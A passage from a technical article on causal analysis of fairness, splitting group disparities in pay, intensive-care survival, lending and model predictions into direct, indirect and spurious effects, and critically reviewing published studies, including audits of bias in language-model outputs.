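The Dutch figure of 0.220 is the effect of sex that doesn't pass through any recorded mediator. It could come from how employers treat women, but also from anything missing from the data, such as career breaks. Zhang and colleagues also assume that nothing in the graph causes sex, so they treat the entire raw gap as an effect of sex, with no spurious part.

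### Pay in the US government

Plečko and Bareinboim split the yearly pay gap between male and female government employees into a direct effect of $9,980 (±$1,049), an indirect effect of $5,126 (±$778) and a spurious part of −$1,675 (±$955). The ± figures are 95% margins of error.

Their formula subtracts the spurious part, −$1,675, which would give a gap of about $16,800. Adding it instead gives $13,431, much closer to the observed gap of $14,000, so the published figure probably has its sign already reversed. If so, differences in age, race and nationality slightly favour women and hide a little of the effect of sex.

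The direct effect is weaker evidence of disparate treatment than Plečko and Bareinboim take it to be, because a mediator missing from the census, such as years with the same agency, would add to the direct effect.

### Predictions of reoffending

Plečko and Bareinboim used COMPAS data to test whether closing the raw gap also removes the effects that make it up. They trained models to predict reoffending, using three standard methods that aim to give racial groups the same average prediction. All three methods greatly reduced the raw gap, but none eliminated the direct, indirect and spurious effects of race.

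They also prove that this is the normal result for linear models. If the strengths of the arrows are random, the most accurate linear predictor with no raw gap will almost never have all three parts equal to zero. The method only has to make the parts cancel, which usually reduces accuracy less than removing each one. Defendants could then lose points for their race and, on average, regain them through age or prior offences.

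### Race and survival in intensive care

*An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (Plečko, Secombe and colleagues, 2025) studies deaths in hospital after admission to intensive care. The Australian data cover 1,035,890 patients, 38,736 of them Indigenous, at 181 hospitals from 2018 to 2024. The US data cover 38,844 patients, 4,640 of them African American, at one Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. In both datasets, about 7.5% of patients died.

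They treated age and sex as background, along with socioeconomic status in Australia, where the records include it. The mediators were chronic health, admission diagnosis and illness severity. The table gives the majority group's death rate minus the minority group's, in percentage points, so a negative number means that minority patients died at a higher rate.

| | Australia | Boston |
|---|---|---|
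| Raw gap | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Spurious part | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Indirect effect | −2.7 | −1.3 |
| Direct effect | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The raw gaps have opposite signs in the two countries, but each of the three parts has the same sign in both. The spurious part favours minority patients mainly because they were younger, by 13.6 years on average in Australia and 6.3 years in Boston. The indirect effect works against them because they arrived in worse chronic health and more often as unplanned admissions. An auditor who looked only at the raw gap in Boston would have missed this disadvantage.

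The researchers found significant interactions between the indirect effect and both the direct and spurious effects in both datasets, so the three parts are not independent contributions. In particular, the direct effect depended on the reason for admission, and it favoured minority patients among those admitted for medical reasons rather than surgery.

That direct effect implies that minority patients survive more often than majority patients of the same age, diagnosis and recorded severity. Plečko and colleagues doubt that the cause is biological, because the two minority groups have very different ancestry and a biological advantage should help surgical patients too. Unrecorded poverty is also an unlikely explanation, since it would normally lower survival.

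They suspect that the advantage comes from poor access to primary care. Early treatment by a family doctor can keep a patient out of intensive care, so the majority patients who do arrive are the more serious cases. Minority patients may arrive with more survivable conditions that earlier treatment would have prevented. The Australian admission rates fit this account. Indigenous people were 182% more likely than others to enter intensive care for a medical reason and 79% more likely to enter after emergency surgery, but 14% less likely to enter after planned surgery. Indigenous patients were also more likely to return to intensive care later.

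If this is right, a direct effect that appears to favour a group results from worse care before the records begin. In response, the researchers built a system to track, area by area, how much more often Indigenous Australians are admitted to intensive care.

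## Comparing several sensitive attributes

Ranking sensitive attributes by the size of their effects can be misleading, because the size of an effect can depend on which values of the attribute the auditor compares. Suppose the lender in the loan example also adds 0.4 percentage points to the chance of approval for each year of an applicant's age, and age is unrelated to ethnic group, region and job security. The total effect of ethnic group is 13 points. The effect of age is 8 points between ages 25 and 45 but 16 points between ages 25 and 65, so the auditor's choice of ages determines whether age ranks below or above ethnic group.

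Analysts sometimes report effects per standard deviation to put them on one scale, but the ranking then depends on who applies. The effect per standard deviation of ethnic group is 6.5 points here, because the two groups are equally large. For age, it is 4.8 points if the standard deviation is 12 years and 7.2 points if it is 18, so a wider mix of ages would rank age first.

Attributes with several categories also need a reference group. If three ethnic groups have approval rates of 70%, 65% and 45%, the gap is 5, 20 or 25 points, depending on which two the auditor compares. Reporting the largest gap biases the comparison towards attributes with many categories, since seven groups give 21 pairs and some will look far apart by chance alone.

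Putting every attribute into one regression causes a different error. In the loan example, a regression of approval on ethnic group, age, region and job security gives 5 points for group and 8 points for a 20-year difference in age. The 5 points are only the direct effect of group, whereas the 8 points are the total effect of age. The total effect of group is larger, at 13 points. Epidemiologists call this mistake the Table 2 fallacy, a name popularised by Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland in 2013. As *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains, a regression applies the same adjustment to every variable in it, even though a variable can be a confounder for one attribute and a mediator for another.

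### A separate adjustment for each attribute

The auditor can avoid the fallacy by drawing one graph with all the attributes and using a separate model to estimate each effect, as *Reflection on modern methods* advises. Suppose the records also include marital status. Ethnic group and age both affect marital status, which affects job security, and all four may affect approval. The total effects then require the following adjustments.

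| Attribute | Adjust for | Leave out, as mediators |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnic group | Region | Marital status, job security |
| Age | Nothing | Marital status, job security |
| Marital status | Ethnic group, age | Job security |

Age confounds the effect of marital status, while marital status mediates the effect of age, so no single regression can give both total effects.

Data alone cannot establish whether to adjust one attribute for another. *Epidemiology of exposure to mixtures* (2020) examines two correlated exposures, such as two pollutants. If one exposure confounds the other's effect on the outcome, including both in a regression removes the bias. But if a hidden cause affects one exposure and the outcome, including both can increase the bias, by a third when the correlation between the exposures is 0.5. The causal graphs for these two cases can produce identical data and regression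 results.

The auditor next estimates every effect on the same outcome, with a confidence interval for each effect and for the difference between them. Suppose the effects are 0.13 and 0.08, each with a margin of error of 0.03. The intervals overlap, but if the estimates are independent, the difference of 0.05 has a margin of about 0.042, so the evidence still suggests that the first effect is larger. Estimates from the same applicants are usually not independent, but the auditor can allow for this by resampling the records many times and recalculating the difference each time.

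The last step is to estimate what happens when two attributes change together. Write S for sex, with 1 for men and 0 for women, and r(a, s) for P(Y = 1 | do(A = a, S = s)). Then

joint effect = r(1,1) − r(0,0)

interaction = r(1,1) − r(1,0) − r(0,1) + r(0,0).

The interaction is the effect of ethnic group on men minus its effect on women. It is zero if the joint effect of sex and ethnic group equals the sum of their separate effects.

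Estimating the interaction requires adjusting for the confounders of both attributes. Testing only whether the effect of ethnic group differs between male and female applicants, whatever the reason, requires less adjustment. Epidemiologists call such a difference effect modification, and *The use of race and ethnicity in air pollution epidemiology* notes that analysts should not adjust for confounding between the modifier, here sex, and the outcome. If the male applicants are older and the lender favours ethnic group 1 only among older people, sex modifies the effect of ethnic group even though changing an applicant's sex would make no difference.

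Interactions also require more data. With four subgroups of equal size, the standard error of the interaction is about twice that of either attribute's average effect, so an auditor needs about four times as many records to detect an interaction as large as that effect. The auditor needs even more records when one subgroup is small.

### When the average effects are zero

Three invented lenders decide only by ethnic group and sex. A quarter of the applicants belong to each combination, and nothing confounds either attribute, so each gap between group averages is a total effect.

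| Lender | Men, group 1 | Women, group 1 | Men, group 0 | Women, group 0 | Effect of group | Effect of sex | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | 50% | 70% | 70% | 50% | 0 | 0 | −40 points |
| Targeted | 70% | 70% | 70% | 50% | 10 points | 10 points | −20 points |
| Additive | 70% | 60% | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 10 points | 0 |

The crossed lender approves 60% of each ethnic group and 60% of each sex. An auditor who tested the attributes separately would find no disparity, although half the applicants have a 20-point disadvantage. The effects of ethnic group on men and on women cancel out, as the effects of sex did at the company that favoured younger men and older women.

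These zeros depend on the mix of applicants. If three-quarters of the applicants in each ethnic group were men, the average effect of ethnic group would be a 10-point disadvantage for group 1, while the effect of sex would stay at zero. Ethnic group would then appear to be the attribute that matters, even though the lender had not changed how it treats anyone.

The targeted and additive lenders have the same average effects but need different remedies. The targeted lender penalises only women in group 0, while the additive lender takes 10 points off every woman and 10 points off everyone in group 0.

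In *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, Kanubala and Valera (2025) reserve the term "intersectional discrimination" for cases like the crossed lender, in which only the interaction differs from zero. They call the additive pattern "multiple discrimination" and a mixture of the two "compounded discrimination". Their definition of intersectional discrimination is stricter than the legal idea behind it, because it excludes a lender that singles out one subgroup. Such a lender always produces average effects as well as an interaction. With subgroups of equal size, both average effects can be zero only if the lender treats men in group 1 as badly as women in group 0.

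Kanubala and Valera's own legal example has the same problem. In *Parris v. Trinity College Dublin*, a pension scheme paid a survivor's pension only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. Ireland did not recognise same-sex partnerships until 2011, when David Parris was over 60. The rule harmed gay members of his generation, so on average it harmed both gay members and older members. The Court of Justice of the European Union nevertheless ruled that a rule could not discriminate on a combination of grounds if it did not discriminate on either ground alone.

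Kanubala and Valera also tested several published measures of intersectional fairness on simulated loan decisions. The measures responded more strongly to additive bias than to interactions. The example of the three lenders suggests why. Each lender has a gap of 20 points between its best-treated and worst-treated subgroups, so a measure based on that gap gives all three the same score.

*Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) recommends Sobol' indices, which divide the variance of a model's output among individual inputs and their interactions. The interaction accounts for all the variance between subgroups at the crossed lender, a third at the targeted lender and none at the additive lender. The indices are less suitable for ranking attributes, because a small group contributes little variance. A 30-point penalty on 2% of applicants produces less variance than a 10-point penalty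 on half of them, even though it harms each affected person three times as much.

Whether an interaction exists also depends on the scale. If the approval rates are 80%, 40%, 40% and 20%, each disadvantage halves an applicant's chances, so there is no interaction on the ratio scale. On the difference scale, the interaction is 20 percentage points.

### Causal models of intersectionality

Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Causal Intersectionality and Fair Ranking*, include interactions in the causal model itself. With G for gender, R for race and M for a mediator, their equation for a candidate's score is

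Y = β₀ + β₁M + β₂G + β₃R + β₄GR + noise,

and the mediator has a similar equation. The coefficient β₄ measures how far the combination departs from the sum of the separate effects. Their method calculates the score each person would have had as a member of one chosen subgroup, then ranks everyone by those scores. The analyst can accept a mediator as a reason for differences by gender but not by race.

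The example of an invented moving company shows how much a ranking of attributes depends on the type of effect. Gender directly changes a job applicant's score by 0.12, and race changes it by 0.08. Gender also changes weight-lifting ability by 1 unit, which adds 0.8 to the score difference, so its total effect is 0.92. The total effect of gender is more than 11 times that of race, although their direct effects are similar. In another version, Black applicants have slightly greater lifting ability, which raises their scores by 0.08. This offsets the direct discrimination against them, so the total effect of race is zero.

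Neither version includes an interaction, but the real data in the extended version, *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking* (2020), suggest some. The researchers ranked 4,162 people in the COMPAS data from lowest to highest risk score and selected the first 500, 1,000 or 1,500, as if for release.

| Subgroup | Share of everyone | Share of those selected |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 25% | 33–38% |
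| White women | 6% | 7–8% |
| Black men | 59% | 46–49% |
| Black women | 10% | 8–10% |

Relative to their numbers, white men did better than white women, while Black men did worse than Black women. In US data on the use of medical care, white women were selected for extra help at the highest rate and Black women at the lowest, so the difference between the sexes again depended on race. *Intersectional Divergence* (2025) found that a model's errors on another dataset, NLSY, differed less by race among women than among men. These are raw comparisons, so they show where interactions may exist without showing that race and sex cause them.

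Removing the estimated effects can create a new imbalance. When Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich treated prior arrests as an unacceptable reason for a difference, the first 500 people in the adjusted COMPAS ranking were all Black. This probably happened because the scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10. Adding the same correction to every white person's score puts all the white people with a score of 1 behind all the Black people with a score of 1.

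The question of what counts as an interaction also arises in tests for individual cases. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, applied an invented admission rule to the records of 21,790 law school applicants. For each non-white woman, they used a causal model to estimate the grades and test score she would have had in a more favoured group. They compared the decisions for 15 applicants like her with those for 15 applicants like her counterfactual self. They found 8 cases of discrimination when they tested race and gender separately and required both tests to indicate it, and 130 when they tested the combination as a single attribute.

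Alvarez and Ruggieri take this as support for legal scholars who want courts to recognise intersectional discrimination. The result is good evidence that requiring proof on each ground separately misses many cases, but it is not evidence of an interaction between race and gender. In the cases that only the combined test found, changing race lowered the average rejection rate from 93% to 23%, while changing gender lowered it only from 96% to 94%, so a test for race alone would probably have found most of them.

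*An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (2022) compares counterfactual error rates between any two subgroups defined by combinations of attributes. These differences also include each attribute's separate effect, so they measure a subgroup's disadvantage rather than the interaction between attributes.

### Testing for interactions in language models

When auditors can choose a model's inputs, they can change two attributes and keep everything else the same. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) did this with 13 open language models in *LLM GerryMandering*. They wrote descriptions of 10,000 fictional Indian people, varying gender identity, age, sexual orientation, socioeconomic status, caste and religion. The models rated each person on 82 questionnaire items about personality, anxiety and depression.

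Many audits report an intersectional bias whenever a combination of attributes differs from a reference group by more than either attribute does alone. Purely additive effects can meet that criterion. If a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression, adding the two effects puts a Muslim woman at a straight-line distance of 5 points from the reference, farther than either attribute alone. Rahul and colleagues created 150 datasets with no interactions and tested 738 pairs of attribute values in each. The usual criterion produced an average of 66.1 false positives per dataset. Their own test, which compares each pair with the sum of its separate effects, produced 0.09.

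On the models' real answers, the usual criterion reported 7.1% of pairs and the new test reported 3.0%, with only about nine pairs per model in common. The figure of 0.09 false reports understates the new test's error rate on real answers, because questionnaires use whole numbers and rounding creates small interactions. When the researchers rounded datasets in which they had planted no interactions, the test still reported at least one pair in 20% of them. Only about half of the pairs it found in the real answers reappeared with a new set of descriptions.

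The causal evidence comes from sets of four descriptions that differ only in two labels. Changing "man" to "transgender person" and "heterosexual" to "queer" produced an interaction in all 13 models. Changing "Brahmin" to "Dalit" and "rich" to "poor working class" produced an interaction larger than a reference comparison in 12 of them. The main test missed the interaction between caste and class because too few descriptions contained each combination. These interactions affect the traits that models attribute to people and are often small. A typical model rated queer transgender people 0.28 points lower on a 21-point anxiety scale than the separate effects of the two labels would predict. Whether such a difference causes harm depends on how someone uses the models' answers.

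### Are attributes with larger effects harder to make fair?

In *Towards Group Fairness with Multiple Sensitive Attributes in Federated Foundation Models*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) use causal effects to explain why a model is harder to make fair for some sensitive attributes than for others. They study federated learning, in which several organisations, called clients, train a shared model without exchanging their data. Each client trains the model on its own records and sends the updated parameters to a server, which averages them.

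They adapted CLIP, a large model that matches images with text, to three tasks. Two used CelebA, a set of over 200,000 celebrity photographs, to predict whether a face had the label "attractive" or "smiling", with gender and age as the sensitive attributes. The third used FairFace, a set of over 108,000 photographs, to predict age, with gender and race as the sensitive attributes. They kept 20% of the images for testing and divided the rest among five clients.

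To reduce bias, they added two penalties during training. One penalized the model for matching an image more closely with one group's description than another's. The other penalized differences between the groups' predictions. They applied the penalties to one attribute at a time, then to both. Separately, they used causal discovery and estimated the total effect of each attribute on the label at each client. The table shows these effects averaged across clients, along with the raw gap in predictions.

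| Task | Attribute | Average effect on label | Initial gap | Change, penalising this attribute alone | Change, penalising both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | Gender | 0.055 | 0.138 | −0.089 | −0.026 |
| Attractive | Age | 0.393 | 0.478 | −0.028 | −0.010 |
| Smiling | Gender | 0.020 | 0.193 | −0.189 | −0.062 |
| Smiling | Age | 0.041 | 0.072 | −0.009 | −0.020 |
| Age group | Gender | −0.088 | 0.068 | −0.008 | −0.038 |
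| Age group | Race | 0.065 | 0.049 | −0.030 | −0.007 |

Yang, Yu and colleagues conclude that the larger an attribute's effect on the label, the harder it is to ensure fairness for that attribute. When they penalised one attribute at a time, the gap shrank less for the attribute with the larger effect in all three tasks. But if effect and difficulty were unrelated, this pattern would still appear in all three tasks by chance one time in eight. When they penalised both attributes, the order reversed on FairFace, where the gender gap shrank by 0.038 and the race gap by 0.007, although gender had the larger effect.

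They also propose a formula in which the effect is inversely proportional to the change in the gap, but the numbers do not fit it. In smile detection, the effect of age is twice that of gender, but the reduction in its gap is 21 times smaller. For attractiveness, the effect of age is seven times that of gender, but the reduction in its gap is only about three times smaller.

Some of the differences may be noise. On FairFace, penalising both race and gender reduced the gender gap by more than penalising gender alone, even though the total penalty was then split between the two. The researchers give no margins of error for the gaps, so it is unclear how much the results would change if they retrained the models.

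The effects vary even more. The effect of gender on the smiling label was 0.394, −0.604, −0.021, −0.227 and 0.559 at the five clients. The average is only 0.020 because large effects in opposite directions cancel out. If we treat the clients as five independent estimates, the average effects of gender and age each have a standard error of about 0.2, ten times the difference between the two averages. If we ignore the signs, the average size is 0.36 for gender and 0.31 for age, which reverses their order and contradicts the claim for this task.

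Yang, Yu and colleagues attribute the variation to imbalanced data. If the images at one client are mostly smiling men and unsmiling women, gender will predict smiling there because of how the images are split among clients. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Survey on Federated Causal Discovery and Inference* that there may be no single graph that fits every client when causal mechanisms differ, and that simply pooling estimates can then be invalid. Adding a random common cause hardly changed the estimates, but that check does not address differences between clients.

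The single effect reported for race is also hard to interpret. The formula compares two values of an attribute, but FairFace has seven racial categories, and the researchers do not specify which they compared. The direction of the effects is uncertain because the formula subtracts the outcome for men from the outcome for women, while the researchers interpret a positive effect as an advantage for men.

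Most importantly, these are effects on the labels in the datasets, not on the model's predictions. In smile detection, gender has a smaller average effect on the label than age does, but a much larger initial gap in predictions (0.193 compared with 0.072). An engineer who used the label effects to decide which gap to close first would have chosen age, which has the smaller gap.

The claim may still be partly right for a reason that has little to do with causation. A perfectly accurate model would reproduce the gap in the labels, so it would have to make errors to close that gap. It should therefore be hard to make a model fair on attributes with large label gaps, whether those gaps are causal or spurious. For attractiveness, penalising both attributes lowered accuracy from 0.758 to 0.727 and still left an age gap of 0.468.

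### What would show that an attribute drives a model's unfairness

To show that gender drives the gap in smile detection, researchers would need to estimate its effect on the predictions. They could edit photographs to change the person's apparent gender while keeping expression, age and lighting the same, and measure how often the model's prediction changes. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes a related approach for models that generate images, which is to change one attribute and measure the effects on others. Measuring those effects would also show whether an edit meant to change gender had changed apparent age.

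The size of the effect also matters. If editing gender changed the rate of "smiling" predictions by 0.18, that effect would account for most of the 0.193 gap. If the change were only 0.02, most of the gap would have other causes, such as men and women smiling at different rates in the photographs. To show that gender matters more than age, the researchers would need to run the same experiment for age and report an uncertainty interval for the difference between the two effects. They would also need separate results for older and younger men and women, in case opposite effects in these groups cancel out in the average.

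Evidence from retraining would help if it included a control, such as penalising an irrelevant attribute like wearing glasses. Penalising gender should reduce the gender gap by more than the control does, and should do so across new training runs and different data splits. In the published results, penalising age alone increased the gender gap in smile detection from 0.193 to 0.264, so a change in a gap after retraining is not enough to identify the gap's cause.

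## Telling the model's share of the gap from the data's

As the smile-detection results suggested, an attribute's effect on the recorded outcome Y can be a poor guide to its effect on the prediction Ŷ. To find the model's share of a gap, an analyst can split the gaps in Y and Ŷ into direct, indirect and spurious parts and compare the results. The analyst adds a node for Ŷ to the causal graph, with arrows from whichever of A, Z and M the model uses.

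A model has copied a part of the gap if that part has the same size and sign in Ŷ as in Y. If only the size differs, the model has amplified a part that is larger in Ŷ and reduced one that is smaller. It has reversed a part whose sign has changed. The table compares several models that the lender might use in place of its officers. The "full score" is the officers' rule, 0.2 + 0.05A + 0.2Z + 0.4M, which an accurate model would learn from the records.

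| | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded approvals | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Full score | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Full score with the group bonus deleted | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| New score trained without ethnic group | 0 | 0.082 | 0.088 | 0.170 |
| Approve if the full score is at least 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Approve if the full score is at least 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.44 |

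The cut-off of 0.50 removes the direct and spurious parts of the gap and makes the indirect part two and a half times as large. The raw gap moves just from 0.21 to 0.20, so an auditor who compared only the raw gaps would wrongly conclude that the cut-off copies the records almost exactly.

The comparison is reliable only if the graph is correct. In the variant where the lender checks credit histories that the records omit, the lender's decisions have a true direct effect of 0.09 and a true effect through jobs of 0.04. The full score still has a direct effect of 0.05 and an indirect effect of 0.08, because it uses only the records. The auditor would find the same two figures for the recorded approvals and conclude that the model had copied both effects, when it had reduced the direct effect and doubled the indirect one.

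### What a cut-off does to a score

*Mind the Gap* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) defines an ideal score as the true frequency of the outcome among people with the same A, Z and M. It proves that, if the assumptions of the Standard Fairness Model hold, this score has the same direct, indirect and spurious effects as the recorded outcome. A model that produces an ideal score can therefore add to the gap only when someone turns the score into a yes or a no.

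Their simplest example is a company that has hired 51% of its male applicants and 49% of its female applicants, with nothing else affecting the decisions. An accurate model gives every man a score of 0.51 and every woman 0.49. If the company now hires anyone with a score of at least 0.5, it hires all the men and none of the women, and the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 100.

They define the margin complement as the decision minus the score. It is 0.49 for each man and −0.49 for each woman. They prove that each part of the gap in decisions is the sum of an effect on the score and an effect on the margin complement. With the lender's cut-off of 0.42, for example, the direct effect of 0.20 is 0.05 from the score plus 0.15 from the cut-off.

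The extra 0.15 comes from applicants who live in a prosperous region but have no secure job. Their scores are 0.45 in group 1 and 0.40 in group 0, so with a cut-off of 0.42, the 5-point bonus determines whether they get a loan. With a cut-off of 0.50, the bonus doesn't change whether anyone gets a loan. How much a cut-off amplifies a difference depends on how many people have scores close to the cut-off.

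Plečko and Bareinboim give a second hiring example in which the cut-off amplifies the effect along every path. If sex directly adds α to the chance of being hired, and a qualification adds β, the direct effect on decisions becomes α/β, which is larger than α because β is below 1. The formula fits a qualification measured on a continuous scale, where some applicants are always near the cut-off, but not the yes-or-no PhD they describe. If the qualification is a PhD and α is small, a cut-off of 0.5 would remove the direct effect, as it does for the lender.

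*Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) reports earlier evidence from models that label the people and objects in photographs. Changing the threshold at which a model assigned a label reduced one measure of bias amplification from 0.040 to 0.001, which was better than a published correction method achieved. An engineer can try other thresholds without retraining the model, so it makes sense to check them first.

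Cut-offs also complicate the legal idea of business necessity. A court that lets a lender consider job security may not have meant to let the lender's cut-off turn an effect of 0.08 into one of 0.20. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore distinguish weak business necessity, which permits a path to carry over the difference already in the outcome, from strong business necessity, which also permits any difference the cut-off adds.

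### Flipping the attribute in the model's input

A quick way to test a trained model is to change the sensitive attribute in each person's record, leave the other entries alone, and see whether the prediction changes. This requires no causal graph or recorded outcomes. Flipping ethnic group changes the lender's full score by 0.05 for every applicant, which equals the direct effect of group on the score.

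If the model has no field for ethnic group, the test has nothing to flip and finds no effect. Suppose an engineer trains a new model on region and job security alone. The model learns the approval rate for each combination of the two, averaged over both groups. Of the applicants with both advantages, 74% belong to group 1, and their bonus raises the average, so the model gives everyone with both advantages 0.837 instead of 0.80. Of the applicants with neither advantage, only 17% belong to group 1, so the score for everyone with neither advantage rises less, from 0.20 to 0.208.

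Region and job security now act as proxies for ethnic group. Through them, group 1 regains about one of the five percentage points it would have lost if the engineer had simply deleted the bonus, so the raw gap is 0.170 instead of 0.160. A closer proxy, such as an applicant's first language, could restore nearly all five. The flip test doesn't detect the point regained through region and job security, or the other 16, which come from the groups' different jobs and regions.

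Flipping can also create records that make no sense. The Adult data list some people as husbands, and changing only their sex produces female husbands. The training data contain few if any such records, so the model's predictions for them may be unreliable.

In *Adaptive Fairness Improvement Based on Causality Analysis*, Zhang and Sun (2022) trained small neural networks on four common datasets. They reported both the raw gap in predictions and the share of predictions that changed when they flipped the sensitive attribute.

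| Data and attribute | Raw gap, percentage points | Predictions that change |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 24.9 | 10.3% |
| Adult, race | 11.9 | 11.7% |
| COMPAS, gender | 22.7 | 7.6% |
| COMPAS, race | 15.1 | 2.8% |
| German credit, gender | 3.1 | 7.8% |

On COMPAS, flipping race changed 2.8% of predictions, so the race field moved the average prediction by at most 2.8 points. Most of the 15.1-point gap probably came through other inputs. In the German credit data, more predictions changed than you would expect from the gap, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the group averages.

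### Effects of single inputs and neurons

In early work, Zhang and Sun also studied how the components of a neural network causally affect its fairness. The network calculates its prediction through layers of intermediate values, called hidden neurons. Knowing which inputs or neurons produced a gap might help an analyst choose a remedy: editing the training data, changing how the network trains, or adjusting its finished predictions. A bad choice can widen the gap between groups, as happened in 20% of the 90 combinations of model, attribute and remedy that Zhang and Sun tried.

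Their procedure is as follows.

1. Fix one input or neuron at the same value for everybody and recalculate the network's unfairness.
2. Repeat this for the other values it can take, and average the results.
3. Count the input or neuron as responsible if the average is higher than the network's original unfairness.
4. If no more than 10% of the inputs and no more than 10% of the neurons are responsible, adjust the predictions. Otherwise, edit the data if the effects vary more among the responsible inputs than among the responsible neurons, and change the training if they do not.

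For gender in the Adult data, three inputs (25%) and 33 neurons (27%) counted as responsible. The effects varied more among the neurons, so the rule called for changing the training. Across ten combinations of dataset and attribute, the kind of remedy the rule called for reduced the raw gap most in seven, and gave the best result in all ten once Zhang and Sun subtracted the loss of accuracy. But they had designed the rule after studying the same models, and it had only three possible outcomes, one of which never occurred.

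The third step is hard to defend because fixing an input for everybody removes whatever that input contributes to the gap. If the lender's auditor fixes job security in the full score, the gap falls from 0.21 to 0.13. Job security would therefore not count as responsible, although it contributes 0.08 of the gap. In a score that adds up its inputs, an input can count as responsible only if it had been narrowing the gap. Under the rule, no input counted as responsible for the COMPAS predictions that change when race changes either, even though race is the only input that differs in that test.

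The method assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated, which rules out proxies. Zhang and Sun's networks had five hidden layers with 124 neurons in total, so the results may not hold for large models.

### Forcing the raw gap to zero

Many methods for making models fairer aim for a raw gap of zero in the predictions. Plečko and Bareinboim proved that, for linear models, the most accurate predictor with no raw gap almost never has all three effects equal to zero. This result, the Fair Prediction Theorem, assumes that the data follow the Standard Fairness Model and that the strength of each arrow is drawn at random between −1 and 1. It also shows that, for any number of background variables and mediators, there is a margin ε such that all three effects lie within ε of zero at most a quarter of the time.

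For the lender, the most accurate linear predictor with no raw gap is

Ŷ = 0.305 − 0.16A + 0.2Z + 0.4M.

Shifting everyone in a group by the same amount closes the gap of 0.21 with the smallest increase in squared error. The predictor takes 10.5 points off each full score in group 1 and adds 10.5 points to each one in group 0, so that both groups average 0.585. The indirect and spurious parts are still 0.08 each, and a new direct effect of −0.16 cancels them, replacing the officers' bonus for group 1 with a penalty.

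The penalty lowers scores from 0.25 to 0.145 even for members of group 1 who have neither a better job nor a better region. One could defend it as compensation for those advantages, but these members don't have them. The penalty follows automatically from requiring equal averages, so nobody has to decide that penalizing these members is fair.

A linear predictor with none of the three effects would have to ignore group, region and job security, and give everyone a score of 0.585. That adds 0.056 to the average squared error, whereas making the effects cancel each other out adds only 0.011. A method that optimizes accuracy and constrains only the raw gap will therefore produce a predictor whose effects cancel out.

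The theorem does not give the size of ε, so it does not show whether the remaining effects are large enough to matter. Reject-option classification, one of the three methods in the earlier COMPAS test, closes the gap by using a different cut-off for each racial group, which makes the decision depend directly on race.

Rewriting the training data until the sensitive attribute is unrelated to every other variable can also fail. Plečko and Bareinboim describe an invented company whose test scores do not depend on gender. Gender had no indirect effect through the test before the rewriting, but had one of −12.5 percentage points afterward.

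*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) proposes a stricter target, causal statistical parity, which requires the direct, indirect and spurious effects on the prediction to each be zero. An analyst can relax the requirement for any path that counts as a business necessity.

### When a language model supplies the mediators too

A scoring model replaces only the last stage of the process and takes applicants' regions and jobs as they are. A language model that writes an applicant's profile may make up the region and job as well. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) separates each stage's contribution to the gap by replacing the real mechanisms with the language model's, one stage at a time.

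| Stage | Taken from a survey | Supplied by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | A, Z, M, Y | Nothing |
| 1 | A, Z, M | Y |
| 2 | A, Z | M, Y |
| 3 | Nothing | A, Z, M, Y |

At each stage, Plečko calculates the direct, indirect and spurious effects and compares them with those in the survey. For an ordinary scoring model, only the first stage can change anything, so comparing Y with Ŷ is a special case of this method.

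Plečko tested ten open-weight models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek, against 8,192 rows from each of three 2023 US surveys. For each row, a model was given the known facts and wrote a short story that had to mention the missing ones. At the second stage of the drug-use survey, for example, the prompt described a white woman aged 30 to 34, and the story had to include her education, her income and whether she had used marijuana in the past month. A second language model, Llama 3.3 70B, then extracted the answers from each story.

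These are the effects in the survey data itself, in percentage points with 95% margins of error. "Minority" means Black or Hispanic, and a positive number means the listed outcome was more common among minority respondents or women.

| Outcome | Comparison | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly marijuana use | Minority minus white | −3.8 ± 1.8 | 0.2 ± 0.7 | 1.8 ± 1.0 |
| Diabetes | Minority minus white | 5.7 ± 2.0 | 2.7 ± 1.3 | −5.2 ± 1.3 |
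| Income below $50,000 | Women minus men | 10.4 ± 1.9 | 0.3 ± 1.3 | 0.5 ± 2.7 |

Measuring three effects at three stages on three surveys gives 27 comparisons per model. Depending on the model, 15% to 44% of the effects were amplified relative to the survey, and 7% to 44% had the opposite sign. Qwen 3.5 27B reversed the most effects, while the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B was among the models that reversed the fewest. Models from the same developer were no more alike in their biases than models from different developers.

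Plečko describes these percentages as shares of the effects that disadvantage minority respondents or women. But each is a multiple of 1/27, so they appear to be shares of all the effects, including the two in the surveys that favour the minority group.

The counts also don't reflect the margins of error. Three of the nine survey effects are indistinguishable from zero, and they make up nine of each model's 27 comparisons. A model that matched the population perfectly could get the "wrong" sign on these about half the time. The scheme has no category for an effect that the model simply copies, so any small difference counts as amplifying or reducing. The two cases that Plečko examines in detail are better evidence.

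### Marijuana and diabetes in two models

The first case is Gemma 3 27B on marijuana use. In the survey, minority respondents were less likely to use marijuana than white respondents of the same age, sex, education and income.

| Mechanisms taken from Gemma | Direct effect of minority status |
|---|---|
| None (survey) | −3.8 ± 1.8 |
| Marijuana use | −1.8 ± 2.7 |
| Marijuana use, education and income | +4.3 ± 2.9 |
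| Everything | −1.0 ± 8.3 |

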